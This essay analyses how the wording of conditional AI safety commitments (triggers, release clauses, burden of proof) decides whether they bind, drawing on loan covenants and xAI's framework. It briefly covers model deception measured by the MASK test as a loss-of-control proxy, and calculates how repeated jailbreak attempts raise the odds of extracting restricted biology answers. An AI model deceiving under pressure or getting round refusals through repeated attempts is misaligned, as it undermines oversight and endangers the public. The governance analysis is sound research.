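# How the logical form of conditional safety commitments determines whether they bind

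## The parts of a conditional commitment

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to do something if a stated condition holds. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have put many of their main safety promises in this form. They promise to add safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model or stop work on it if the safeguards are not ready. Whether such a promise changes what a company does depends heavily on how the condition is worded, including small words like "and", "all" and "unless".

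Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzes one example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The danger is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to, but a model that could coach anybody would end the shortage of expertise. The commitment applies, roughly, if a model can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could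 run without the developer's controls). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

The "if" part is the trigger. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and most companies call it a capability threshold, meaning a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards. In notes, he defined some of the terms in his tripwire. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" is, for instance, more than 10 percent. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

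The next part is the evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. The ideal experiment would give such amateurs basic equipment and the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that is too dangerous to run. Karnofsky lists three substitutes: laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, trials in which a human expert stands in for the model, and written questions about chemistry and biology, which are the cheapest option and were by far the most common in 2024. A model that fails the questions probably couldn't help someone make a weapon, while one that passes might be able to. Because the tests are so indirect, he suggests a buffer, with the developer acting when the tests indicate that the model is close to having the dangerous ability rather than waiting until it clearly has it.

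Someone then has to declare that the condition holds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee decides. It reviews twelve such policies and finds that most policies qualify their most important promises with phrases like "may consider", and that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

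The required action is what the developer must do once the trigger condition is met. In Karnofsky's example, it is two kinds of protection, with a halt as the fallback. A commitment may also have a release clause, which lifts or loosens it in stated circumstances, and the developer nearly always keeps the power to amend it.

Companies publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks, their policies on severe risks from their most capable models. METR counted twelve frameworks by December 2025, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Most followed a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and four more companies joined later. In the full text, reproduced in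 the policy archive AGORA, the companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to assess whether a model has breached them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep the risk below the threshold.

That is a strong "then", but the other parts are softer. Work may continue if the companies themselves "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so each company decides for itself. The text ends by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but it doesn't specify who should be able to do so. The companies' approaches also "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

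### Truth, declaration, performance

A promise binds a developer when it makes the developer act differently than it otherwise would have. A developer can therefore keep a promise that doesn't bind it. If its models never reach the threshold, it keeps the promise by doing nothing, because an if-then promise can't be broken while the "if" part is false. It also keeps the promise if it would have added the safeguards anyway. So a developer's having kept a promise is poor evidence that the promise binds it.

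A conditional commitment produces a safeguard only if the trigger becomes true, somebody with authority declares it true, and the developer carries out what it promised. A promise can fail at any of these three stages, and the failures look alike from outside because each time no safeguard appears.

A commitment may fail to trigger because the drafter defined the condition so narrowly that it doesn't cover the form the danger takes. The condition may also be met but never declared met, because nobody runs the test, the test misses the ability, or the decider would rather not know. Karnofsky, who began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025, mainly on its framework, gives evidence that this last risk is real. In his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant abilities,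 because the opposite finding would have forced a pause on Anthropic alone under the policy of that time. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, lists the same incentive among the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy and dropping its promise to pause.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, cites a study which found that AI companies' performance on earlier voluntary commitments was uneven, best on watermarking and similar labels of origin and worst on protecting model weights. Karnofsky goes further and says he does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy of this sort. He is an interested party, but his remark is as unfavorable to his employer as to its rivals.

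The more burdensome the required action is, the more a decider stands to lose by declaring the trigger true. A drafter who makes the "then" harsher may therefore only shift the failure from not taking the required action to not declaring the trigger true in the first place.

A promise can also bind before its trigger holds. Christopher Painter, METR's policy director, has advised many companies on their frameworks. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), he writes that once leaders see that missing safeguards could one day hold up the next model, they hire security and safety staff whom they would not otherwise have hired. Karnofsky writes that this kind of pressure was a main goal of the 2023 proposal and that a voluntary pause never was. Painter points to the prospect of a halt as the source of the pressure, while Karnofsky thinks that at Anthropic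 most of it came from having a publicly declared goal that leadership backed, with embarrassment as the penalty for missing it. If Painter is right, the effect should fade as people stop believing that the trigger will ever be declared.

### And, or, all, unless

Write A for the trigger and B for the required action. The plain promise is "if A, then B", or A → B.

Joining conditions with "and" makes a conjunctive trigger, (A₁ ∧ A₂) → B, whose conditions must all hold at once. Adding a condition this way commits the developer to less, because B is due in fewer situations. Joining conditions with "or" makes a disjunctive trigger, (A₁ ∨ A₂) → B, which commits the developer to more, because it amounts to two separate promises, A₁ → B and A₂ → B. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is disjunctive. A model meets it if it can either enable an expert to develop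 a highly dangerous novel threat or, with tools attached, complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

An "or" in the "then" part weakens a commitment, because the party making it can choose which option to carry out and can be expected to choose the less demanding one. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold or implement additional protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. This commitment has the form A → (B₁ ∨ B₂), so the company could keep it without putting work on hold.

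Now add a release clause. "Do B if A, unless C" is the same promise as "do B if A and not C":

(A ∧ ¬C) → B

The two versions are equivalent because both require B when A is true and C is false, and neither requires anything in any other case. Every release clause is therefore another condition in the trigger, wherever it appears in the document, and a promise that seems to have one condition may have three or four. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic's older policy, where a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

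Rewriting a release clause as part of the trigger condition also changes "some" to "no" and "or" to "and". Karnofsky's suggested clause for early promises would let a developer stop complying if some actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. The trigger then requires that *no* outside actor is close, so a single one is enough to release the developer from the promise. Similarly, "unless C₁ or C₂" becomes "and not C₁, and not C₂".

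METR's suggested wording, which Karnofsky gives in a note, makes the exception harder to invoke. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, so the commitment binds in more cases than it would with either condition alone. A developer that invoked the exception would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

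A promise to adopt a safeguard once all rivals have done so can be much less likely to take effect than a promise to adopt it once at least one has. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of adopting the safeguard. The first promise has about a 33 percent chance of taking effect, and the second has a more than 99.9 percent chance.

A claim about "all" members of a group is also true when the group is empty. "Every rival at the frontier has matching safeguards" is true if there are no rivals at the frontier, because there is no rival to serve as a counterexample. A developer that had promised to act on that condition would have to act once it pulled far enough ahead to be alone. If the condition were instead "Some rival at the frontier has matching safeguards", it would be false in that situation, and the developer would not have to act. Whoever decides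 which companies count as frontier rivals can therefore change whether the promise applies, even if no company changes what it does.

The power to amend adds another condition, usually unwritten. B is due if A holds, no release applies, *and the policy still reads this way on the day*. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing on a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. On this view, the real condition was whether Anthropic's leadership thought a pause was a good idea. Karnofsky replied that anyone should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 onward, so the company has used this power repeatedly.

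The critic is right about the logic, but I think logic alone would settle the matter only if the commitment could also be amended freely.

A company that weakens a promise has to do so in public, and people who relied on the old wording complain, as they did in that thread. How much this restrains the company depends on whether outsiders can see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues tracked revisions to two frameworks, one from xAI and one from Google DeepMind, and found that some promises became weaker without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its promise.

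### How much proof

Two promises about the same danger can set different standards of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a condition counts as met. Compare "we will add safeguards if tests show that the model can do X" with "we will add safeguards unless tests rule out that it can". The first promise might take effect when the probability that the model can do X, given the available evidence, is above 0.95, and the second when it is above 0.05. Between those values, only the second promise requires the developer to add safeguards.

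Much of the evidence doesn't clearly show that the risk is either low or high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold crossed. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this period the "grey zone" and expects it to last.

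"Ruled out" also needs a number. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability fully, so a promise that demanded certainty would apply to every model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes his answer, the "limit eval", which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. For example, the model could walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it, and act. Painter reported in early 2025 that it was already getting harder to prove that models lacked an ability. METR had built AI research tasks meant to take human experts eight hours, and models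 did about as well on them as the humans had done in their first two hours.

A commitment also changes when its condition is "we have clear evidence that X is true" rather than "X is true". X can be true for a long time before anyone has clear evidence of it, and a developer that does not look for evidence will never have any. Requiring clear evidence therefore weakens a commitment when the requirement is in the trigger, but strengthens it when the requirement is in a release clause, because "unless we have clear evidence that a rival is ahead" is harder to invoke than "unless a rival is ahead".

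### The odds

If a commitment applies only when several conditions all hold, the chance that it applies depends on how the conditions are correlated as well as on how likely each one is. Suppose its trigger has four conditions joined by "and", each 80 percent likely to hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, if they are independent, and 0.8 if they always hold or fail together. It is only 0.2 if no two ever fail together, because the four 20 percent chances of failure then add up to 80 percent.

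The low end can occur in practice. A trigger might require both a clear lead over rivals and strong public evidence of danger. If such evidence tends to build up only after several companies have comparable models, the lead will often be gone before the evidence is strong enough.

Joining conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. If four alternatives are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of holding, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

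Then somebody has to notice and declare. If the decider detects and declares each true condition only some of the time, again independently, the two kinds of trigger suffer very unequally:

| Chance of declaring each true condition | All of four conditions, each 80% likely | At least one of four, each 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A conjunctive trigger requires all four conditions to be declared met, while a disjunctive trigger requires only one. If the developer then follows through 80 percent of the time, the probability falls from 0.27 to about 0.21. These numbers are invented and real conditions are rarely independent, but the direction of the effect holds quite generally.

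### Two errors

A trigger can fire when it should not (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it should (a miss). Adding conditions with "and" makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, while adding alternatives with "or" does the reverse. No wording eliminates both errors, and anyone who calls a trigger too narrow or too broad is judging which error is worse.

Karnofsky's rule for choosing tripwires is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits lost through delay. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the developer doesn't act, L the damage it would cause, K the cost of the required action, and r the share of the danger that the action removes. Acting is worth it when p × r × L exceeds K. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage, the scale Karnofsky uses for his most serious threats, and a delay would cost $1 billion.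 If the delay removes all the danger, the developer should act once p exceeds 1 percent. If rivals would create nine tenths of the danger anyway, r is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 10 percent.

The respectable case for conditions about rivals rests on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what other developers already create. Karnofsky has further reasons for wanting narrow or flexible conditions. A false alarm takes safety staff away from more useful work, encourages people to follow only the letter of a rule they think is silly, and can turn a whole industry against such rules. He also fears that a developer that paused alone on weak evidence would seem to be crying wolf.

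All of this is reasonable, but a developer that simply did not want to stop would argue the same things. The wording of a condition determines how easily such a developer could use these arguments to avoid stopping, even though a reader can't tell the developer's motive from the wording.

### Four forms

Conditions in AI frameworks, like those in much older contracts and treaties, take a few recurring forms, each with its own weakness. A conjunctive trigger applies only if several conditions are all true, and it tends to fail because at least one of them is not. Each added condition usually makes the trigger less likely to be met, and release clauses add conditions that are easy to overlook.

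A relative-position condition concerns how a developer compares with its rivals. Whether it is met depends on what other companies do, often in secret, so the developer may be unable to tell, and outsiders are even less able to. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. According to Williams and Freund, since February 2026 Anthropic has made safeguards beyond its current ones conditional on other companies adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead.

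A self-judged condition counts as met only when the party that made the promise says it is. Nobody can accuse a developer of failing to act on such a condition after it was met, because it isn't met until the developer says so. The promise may still bind a developer that judges honestly, or one that has to give reasons to people who can punish a bad answer.

An outsider can use a stated measure to check whether a verifiable threshold has been crossed, which makes it much harder for the developer not to declare it. But the measure may track the danger badly or reward a developer for training its model to the test. Such thresholds are still scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds (the trigger), genuinely independent audits (the evidence) and clear decision authority (the decider).

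One clause can combine several of these forms. METR's release wording joins two conditions with "and", one of which concerns other developers. The developer judges whether it has strong enough reason to invoke them.

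## Loan covenants and the ratios lenders can check

Verifiable thresholds are scarce in AI frameworks, but lenders have written them into loan contracts for decades, and researchers have studied thousands of companies that approached or crossed them. A loan covenant is a promise that a borrower makes in addition to its promise to repay. A financial covenant is one tied to a number in the company's accounts, such as a promise to keep debt below five times yearly earnings or net worth (assets minus liabilities) above $1 billion.

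Lenders want such promises because the owners of a company don't bear the whole loss if it fails. Once they have the money, they may take bigger risks, borrow more elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. A lender that could act only after a missed payment would often act too late, so a covenant lets it intervene while the company can still pay. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, call financial covenants "tripwires", which is also Karnofsky's word for the "if" part of an AI commitment.

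On paper, a company that breaches a financial covenant is in default even if it has never missed a payment, and the lender may cut off further credit, demand full repayment and seize the collateral. The trigger is a ratio outside its limit, and the required action is to repay if the lender asks.

### When the test applies

A maintenance covenant applies all the time, and the lender usually tests it every quarter. The borrower sends a compliance certificate with its financial statements, typically 45 to 60 days after the quarter ends, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *Financial Covenants in Private Credit Transactions* (2026). So the lender learns of a breach, though late, whether or not the borrower has done anything.

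An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower wants to do something such as take on more debt, buy another company or pay a dividend. If the ratio is over the limit at that moment, the borrower is not allowed to go ahead. A company whose earnings collapse while it does none of these things would breach a maintenance covenant but not an incurrence covenant. Loans that have only incurrence covenants are called "covenant-lite".

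A springing covenant is a maintenance covenant that applies only while the borrower is using a large enough part of a credit line. The Belgian telecoms company Telenet has one. As Telenet's *Debt information* (2026) sets out, its debt may not exceed 6.0 times its earnings, but this limit applies only if the company has drawn 40 percent or more of its revolving credit facilities, which are credit lines that it can use and repay as it likes. The trigger is therefore conjunctive:

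(at least 40% drawn ∧ ratio above 6.0) → default

On June 30, 2026, neither condition held. The ratio was 3.3, so with net debt unchanged, Telenet's earnings would have had to fall by about 45 percent for the ratio to reach the limit. Telenet had also drawn none of the €625 million available, and would have had to draw about €250 million before the test applied.

Companies in trouble tend to need their credit lines, so those with high ratios will often have drawn heavily on them. But the borrower controls how much it draws, and a company with a ratio of 7 can stop at 39 percent and remain in compliance. The covenant still binds that company indirectly by limiting further borrowing, since the company can't draw the rest of its credit without defaulting. The lender loses the early warning that a quarterly test would have given.

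### Over the limit, and passing

The usual test divides debt by EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of the cash a business generates in a year. Suppose a company owes $640 million, its EBITDA is $100 million and its limit is 5.0. The ratio is 6.4, and the company is in breach.

Loan contracts rarely use that plain figure. They define an adjusted EBITDA, to which the borrower may add certain items, called addbacks. Some addbacks reverse an unusual cost, such as severance pay, while others add money that the company hasn't made yet. Davis Polk's *EBITDA addbacks in BSL financings* (2026), a law firm's guide to loans that banks sell on to many investors, reproduces a typical clause on cost savings. The borrower may count the yearly savings that it projects "in good faith" from steps it has taken or expects to take within, say, 36 months, as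 though the savings had begun on the first day of the period being tested. A company that plans to cut staff next year can therefore report this year's earnings as if those people had already left. The clause doesn't reverse the addition if the cuts never happen.

Lenders' main protection is a cap on the expected savings a company may add to EBITDA. The cap is often 25 to 30 percent of EBITDA, which can be measured before or after the addition. Suppose the company in the example, with EBITDA of $100 million, expects to save $30 million a year and has a cap of 25 percent. If the contract uses EBITDA before the addition, the company may add only $25 million. If it uses EBITDA after the addition, the total may rise to $100 million ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about $133 million, so the company may add the whole $30 million.

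| Earnings counted in the test | EBITDA | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Result against a limit of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expected savings | $100 million | 6.40 | Breach |
| Savings, cap measured before the addition | $125 million | 5.12 | Breach |
| Savings, cap measured after the addition | $130 million | 4.92 | Pass |

The company has the same debt, sales and limit in all three rows. Whether it is in default depends on a plan to cut costs and on a phrase about how to calculate a percentage. Davis Polk's sample clause doesn't apply the cap to savings connected with the deal that the loan paid for.

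The standard of proof for these savings also matters. Older clauses required them to be "factually supportable", which might mean that the borrower had already identified the employees it would dismiss. Davis Polk reports that this wording has become less common in such loans, because it is hard to factually support something a company expects to do in three years. CreditSights, a credit research firm, compares such wordings and lists a clause that relies on the company's good-faith projection under "Worst".

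A covenant like this combines a verifiable threshold with a self-judged condition. The division is easy to check, but the denominator includes savings that count when the borrower believes in them. The covenant can therefore become easier to meet over the years even if the parties never change the limit. Even without abuse, the choice of definition can change the result substantially. Telenet's ratio on that day in June was 3.3 as its covenant measures it and 4.4 by the company's broader measure, net total leverage.

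American bank regulators ran into this problem after issuing guidance in 2013 on lending to heavily indebted companies. Companies then tried to keep their debt below six times EBITDA so that regulators would not flag their loans as too risky, and a credit analyst at the rating agency S&P told Institutional Investor that aggressive use of addbacks accelerated. Faria-e-Castro, Gopalan and colleagues (2021) treated the guidance as a natural experiment, arguing that it increased addbacks for reasons unrelated to the borrowers' health. They found that these addbacks made a loan more likely to fall into delinquency or default. Two federal agencies withdrew the guidance in December 2025 (PitchBook, *US Private Credit & Middle Market Quarterly Wrap*, 2025).

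Companies often fail to earn the amounts they add to EBITDA. *EBITDA Addbacks in M&A* (Koeppel, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 S&P study in which addbacks made up 29 percent of adjusted EBITDA in the average company sale. About a quarter of these addbacks were expected savings and benefits of combining businesses. Only 8 percent of the companies earned more in their first year than management had projected before the sale. An earlier S&P review of deals from 2015 to 2019, reported in the trade publication ABL Advisor, found that the ratio of net debt to EBITDA was on average 2.8 higher than forecast in 2018 and 3.3 higher in 2019. These studies cover the earnings that sellers and borrowers present when they raise money. The figure in the covenant can differ, but it includes the same kinds of addback. *AI future savings is latest EBITDA tweak to jolt debt investors* (Accounting Today, 2026)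 reports that by September 2026 companies had begun adding the savings they expect from AI.

Outsiders who need to compare a figure across companies have to define it themselves. S&P Global Ratings (2022) does this for its credit ratings. It explains that if it accepted borrowers' adjusted earnings and projections, its initial ratings would be higher and it would have to lower them as actual results came in.

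### Just inside the line

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, found evidence that companies try to stay within the limits in their loan covenants. Using a large database of private loan agreements, they calculated each borrower's slack, the distance between its actual figure and its limit, for each quarter. In a histogram of the results, unusually few borrowers fell just short of the limit and unusually many just met it. If companies did not care about the limit, similar numbers would land slightly above and slightly below it.

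The clustering shows that the covenant binds some borrowers even before its trigger is met, but not how they stayed within the limit. A company might have postponed a risky purchase, as the lender wanted, or booked a sale a few weeks early.

Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the work with different histogram bar widths, another calculation of slack and another statistical test. The original finding mostly held, though it was sensitive to bar width, and it also held in newer data from 2000 to 2019. But they found no support for it in the most common financial covenants.

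One possible reason is that borrowers have less need to steer their reported results when the contract lets them adjust the earnings afterwards. Another is that the clustering exists but researchers can't see it, because the published accounts they work from don't contain the adjusted figures that the lender receives. Dichev and Skinner studied limits on net worth and on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), for which the published numbers are close to the contractual ones.

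Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, chose the same two covenants because they are easy to check. They note that "debt" in a debt-to-EBITDA test may mean long-term debt, total debt, secured debt or something else, depending on the loan, but this was the most common covenant in their data. The best evidence on what covenants do therefore comes from the ones that are easiest to check, and it may overstate how well the rest work.

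### After a breach

Lenders seldom demand their money back after a breach. They look more closely at the company and then usually waive the breach for a fixed period, sometimes in exchange for new terms. Griffin and colleagues read the filings that American public companies made after new violations between 1997 and 2019, looking for any of four serious consequences: a higher interest rate, a smaller credit commitment, a required repayment, or a requirement to sell assets or raise capital. In more than half of cases, they found none of these, and the lender had waived the breach.

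Chava and Roberts tested whether covenants change what borrowers do, even though lenders forgive half of breaches. Companies that breach covenants are often doing badly and might cut their investment anyway, so comparing them with healthy companies would prove little. Chava and Roberts instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff. If a contract requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion is in much the same condition as one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender can call in the loan. A sudden difference in investment at the cutoff is therefore likely to come from the breach itself.

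Chava and Roberts studied loans made between 1994 and 2005. After a breach, a company's quarterly investment fell by about 1 percent of its capital, to 13 percent below its earlier level. Companies close to the limit showed nearly the same drop as the full sample. The clustering that Dichev and Skinner found weakens this design, because if more skillful or less scrupulous managers steer their companies to the safe side, companies on either side of the limit are not quite alike. The effect remained when Chava and Roberts controlled for signs of manipulated earnings.

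The drop varied widely. It was 1.7 percent of capital among companies that had never dealt with their lender before, and 0.2 percent among those that had breached a covenant with a long-standing lender. It was 2.3 percent where there was a single lender and 0.3 percent where a large group shared the loan. Chava and Roberts conclude that lenders step in where they have most reason to distrust the managers. The difference between one lender and many might also reflect how hard it is for many creditors to agree.

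Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) searched the filings of all American nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10 to 20 percent reported a covenant violation in any given year. After a violation, acquisitions, investment, debt and shareholder payouts all fell, and companies replaced their chief executives more often. The violators' performance then improved on average. Some of this would probably have happened without a covenant, since boards also dismiss executives for bad results, but the changes came at the same time as contract amendments that tightened restrictions.

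When a borrower breaches a covenant, the lender can threaten to call in the loan and so gain a say in how much the borrower invests, which until then only the managers decided. The lender rarely has to carry out the threat. A waiver doesn't show that the covenant failed, because the lender still had the chance to review the situation and decide what to do, which is most of what it bargained for. But if the lender reviewed the situation and changed nothing, there is little sign that the covenant affected the borrower beyond the trouble of asking for a waiver.

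Promises to halt AI development require such a harsh action that people are discouraged from declaring the trigger met. Loan covenants reduce this problem because the lender can respond to a breach with anything from a free waiver to foreclosure, so it can acknowledge a small breach without causing a disaster. The borrower still has reason to hide a breach, but the lender decides how to respond.

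### Fewer alarms

Covenants have become much looser. The share of American public companies that reported a violation in a given year fell by about 70 percent between 1997 and 2019. It peaked at 18 percent in the 2001 recession and was around 5 percent from 2012 onward. The average loan had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016. Breaching any one of them is a default, so they form a disjunctive trigger, and each covenant that lenders drop removes one way to trigger a default. The tightest remaining covenant also left borrowers about three times as much slack as before.

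Griffin and colleagues argue that much of this is good contract design. A violation by a healthy company is a false alarm, which costs both sides time and fees and exposes the borrower to a lender that may exploit its position. During the 2008 crisis, lenders that were themselves in trouble were more likely to cut a company's credit after a violation, even if the company was sound. A distressed company that violates nothing is a miss. If q is the share of companies in distress, the best limit is the one that minimizes

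(1 − q) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm) + q × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss)

A tighter limit raises the false-alarm rate and lowers the miss rate. The expected total cost of these errors is lowest where the odds that a company exactly at the limit is in distress equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, the best limit is where about one such company in 21 is in distress. If false alarms become more expensive, perhaps because a hundred investment funds now share a loan that one bank used to hold, the best limit is looser. Lenders may therefore loosen a limit without being careless.

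The data mostly fit this account. False alarms fell from more than 5 percent of healthy companies a year to less than 0.5 percent, which explains 61 percent of the decline in violations. Another 25 percent came from fewer companies being in distress, and only 14 percent came from covenants catching a smaller share of the distressed companies. Griffin and colleagues attribute much of the change to the market, where borrowers had become larger and lenders had become more numerous and less closely involved.

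But the share of distressed companies that covenants caught did fall, from above 70 percent to around 50 percent after the financial crisis. In a sample of 403 bankruptcies, creditors recovered about 10 percentage points less of what they were owed if the company had reported no violation in the year before bankruptcy. Changes in the kinds of borrower and lender don't explain all of the loosening after 2012, and Griffin and colleagues suspect that low interest rates and eager investors contributed. In *Discussion*, a response to an earlier draft, Chodorow-Reich (2021) also lists lenders' appetite for higher returns or greater risk as a possible explanation.

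The sample leaves out most companies owned by private equity firms, the borrowers best known for generous addbacks, because their shares don't trade publicly. The model also includes only costs to the borrower and its lenders, which is reasonable for an ordinary loan because they bear most of the loss. With a dangerous AI model, much of the harm from a miss would fall on people who had no part in writing the threshold, so a limit that suited the developer and its customers could still be far too loose.

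The law firm Sidley reports that maintenance tests remain in the vast majority of private credit deals, in which a few funds lend directly and keep the loan. The parties typically set the limit so that earnings can fall 25 to 35 percent short of the borrower's own projections before the borrower is in breach. Paul Weiss, another law firm, describes covenant-lite terms as commonplace even in direct lending, so practice evidently varies. In the market for loans that banks sell on, Octus' *US Leveraged Loans Pushback Debut Tracker* (2026) counted changes to important covenant terms in 59 percent of the new loans it followed in the first half of 2026, and in 83 percent of those that financed buyouts. The most common concession was a tighter test for taking on more debt. Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans' Last Line of Defense* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency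 Moody's examined more than a hundred risky loans from 2024 and 2025 and warned that some of the remaining maintenance covenants were becoming more permissive.

### Whose signature

A ratio in a loan contract does little unless someone has a reason to check it. Lenders read compliance certificates because they lose money when a borrower fails, so they have less reason to read them after selling the loan. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues found that banks arranging loans with more addbacks were also more likely to sell down their own share.

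The figures in covenant ratios come from accounts that outside auditors check every year, under rules the borrower didn't write. This makes a net worth covenant harder to dispute than one based on adjusted earnings, which is in turn harder to dispute than a clause about a "material adverse change" in the business. American securities rules also require public companies to disclose any breach they haven't cured, and any waiver that runs past the date of the accounts. A fixed test date matters because it keeps the borrower from avoiding the test. Incurrence and springing covenants give up part of that protection, since whether the ratio is tested depends partly on what the borrower chooses to do.

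The borrower also can't change the limit alone. In early 2019 Orion Group Holdings, an American construction company, feared it would miss its covenants and asked its lead bank for relief. In May the two sides signed the sixth amendment to their agreement. Griffin and colleagues count this as a violation even though Orion asked in time. Loan contracts are thus hardly more permanent than AI frameworks, but Orion needed its lender's signature to change its promise, while Anthropic could publish a new version of its policy without outside approval.

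## Numerical and comparative thresholds at xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

In August 2025 xAI adopted a risk management framework with two numerical limits, similar to the ratios in a loan contract (xAI, 2025). A system was acceptable for deployment if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test, and answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A draft from six months earlier had only placeholders (xAI, 2025). For a virology test on which the average expert scored 22.1 percent, the threshold was "X%", with 15 percent as an example.

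MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI used the MASK score as a proxy for the risk of losing control of an AI system, reasoning that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed, and xAI did not explain why it set the limit at 50 percent.

The restricted questions are closer to the harm. xAI wrote them with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and had its models withhold detailed help with critical steps toward a weapon, such as getting around controls on the supply of biological materials. But the question set is private, and the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. If a user has a 5 percent chance of getting an answer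 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer after 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. xAI's figure is an average over many questions, so a real user's chance might be much higher or lower, depending on the question.

xAI ran the tests itself. The phrase "system deployment" suggests that it would test the finished product, filters included, but xAI didn't specify a version, although it offers different features to consumers, businesses and government agencies. Nor did it spell out what would happen if a system failed. A system that misses an acceptance criterion presumably should not go out, but xAI added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with strong hacking abilities that it might give to trusted defenders. The example is sensible, but the exception isn't confined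 to it, so the promise had this form:

(score over the limit ∧ benefits don't outweigh the risk) → don't deploy

xAI would judge the second condition.

The MASK limit soon became an issue with Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI said the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of the same critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, counts the results as a missed limit. It objects that the limit had no exception for a model's purpose, and that xAI also hadn't reported whether the model met its limit on restricted questions. xAI deployed the model anyway, in effect granting itself the kind of waiver that a borrower would have needed from its lender.

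xAI's updated framework, issued on December 30 (xAI, 2025), kept both numbers, but the next version, which took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026), removed them. The company now promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, and its decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new version still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them.

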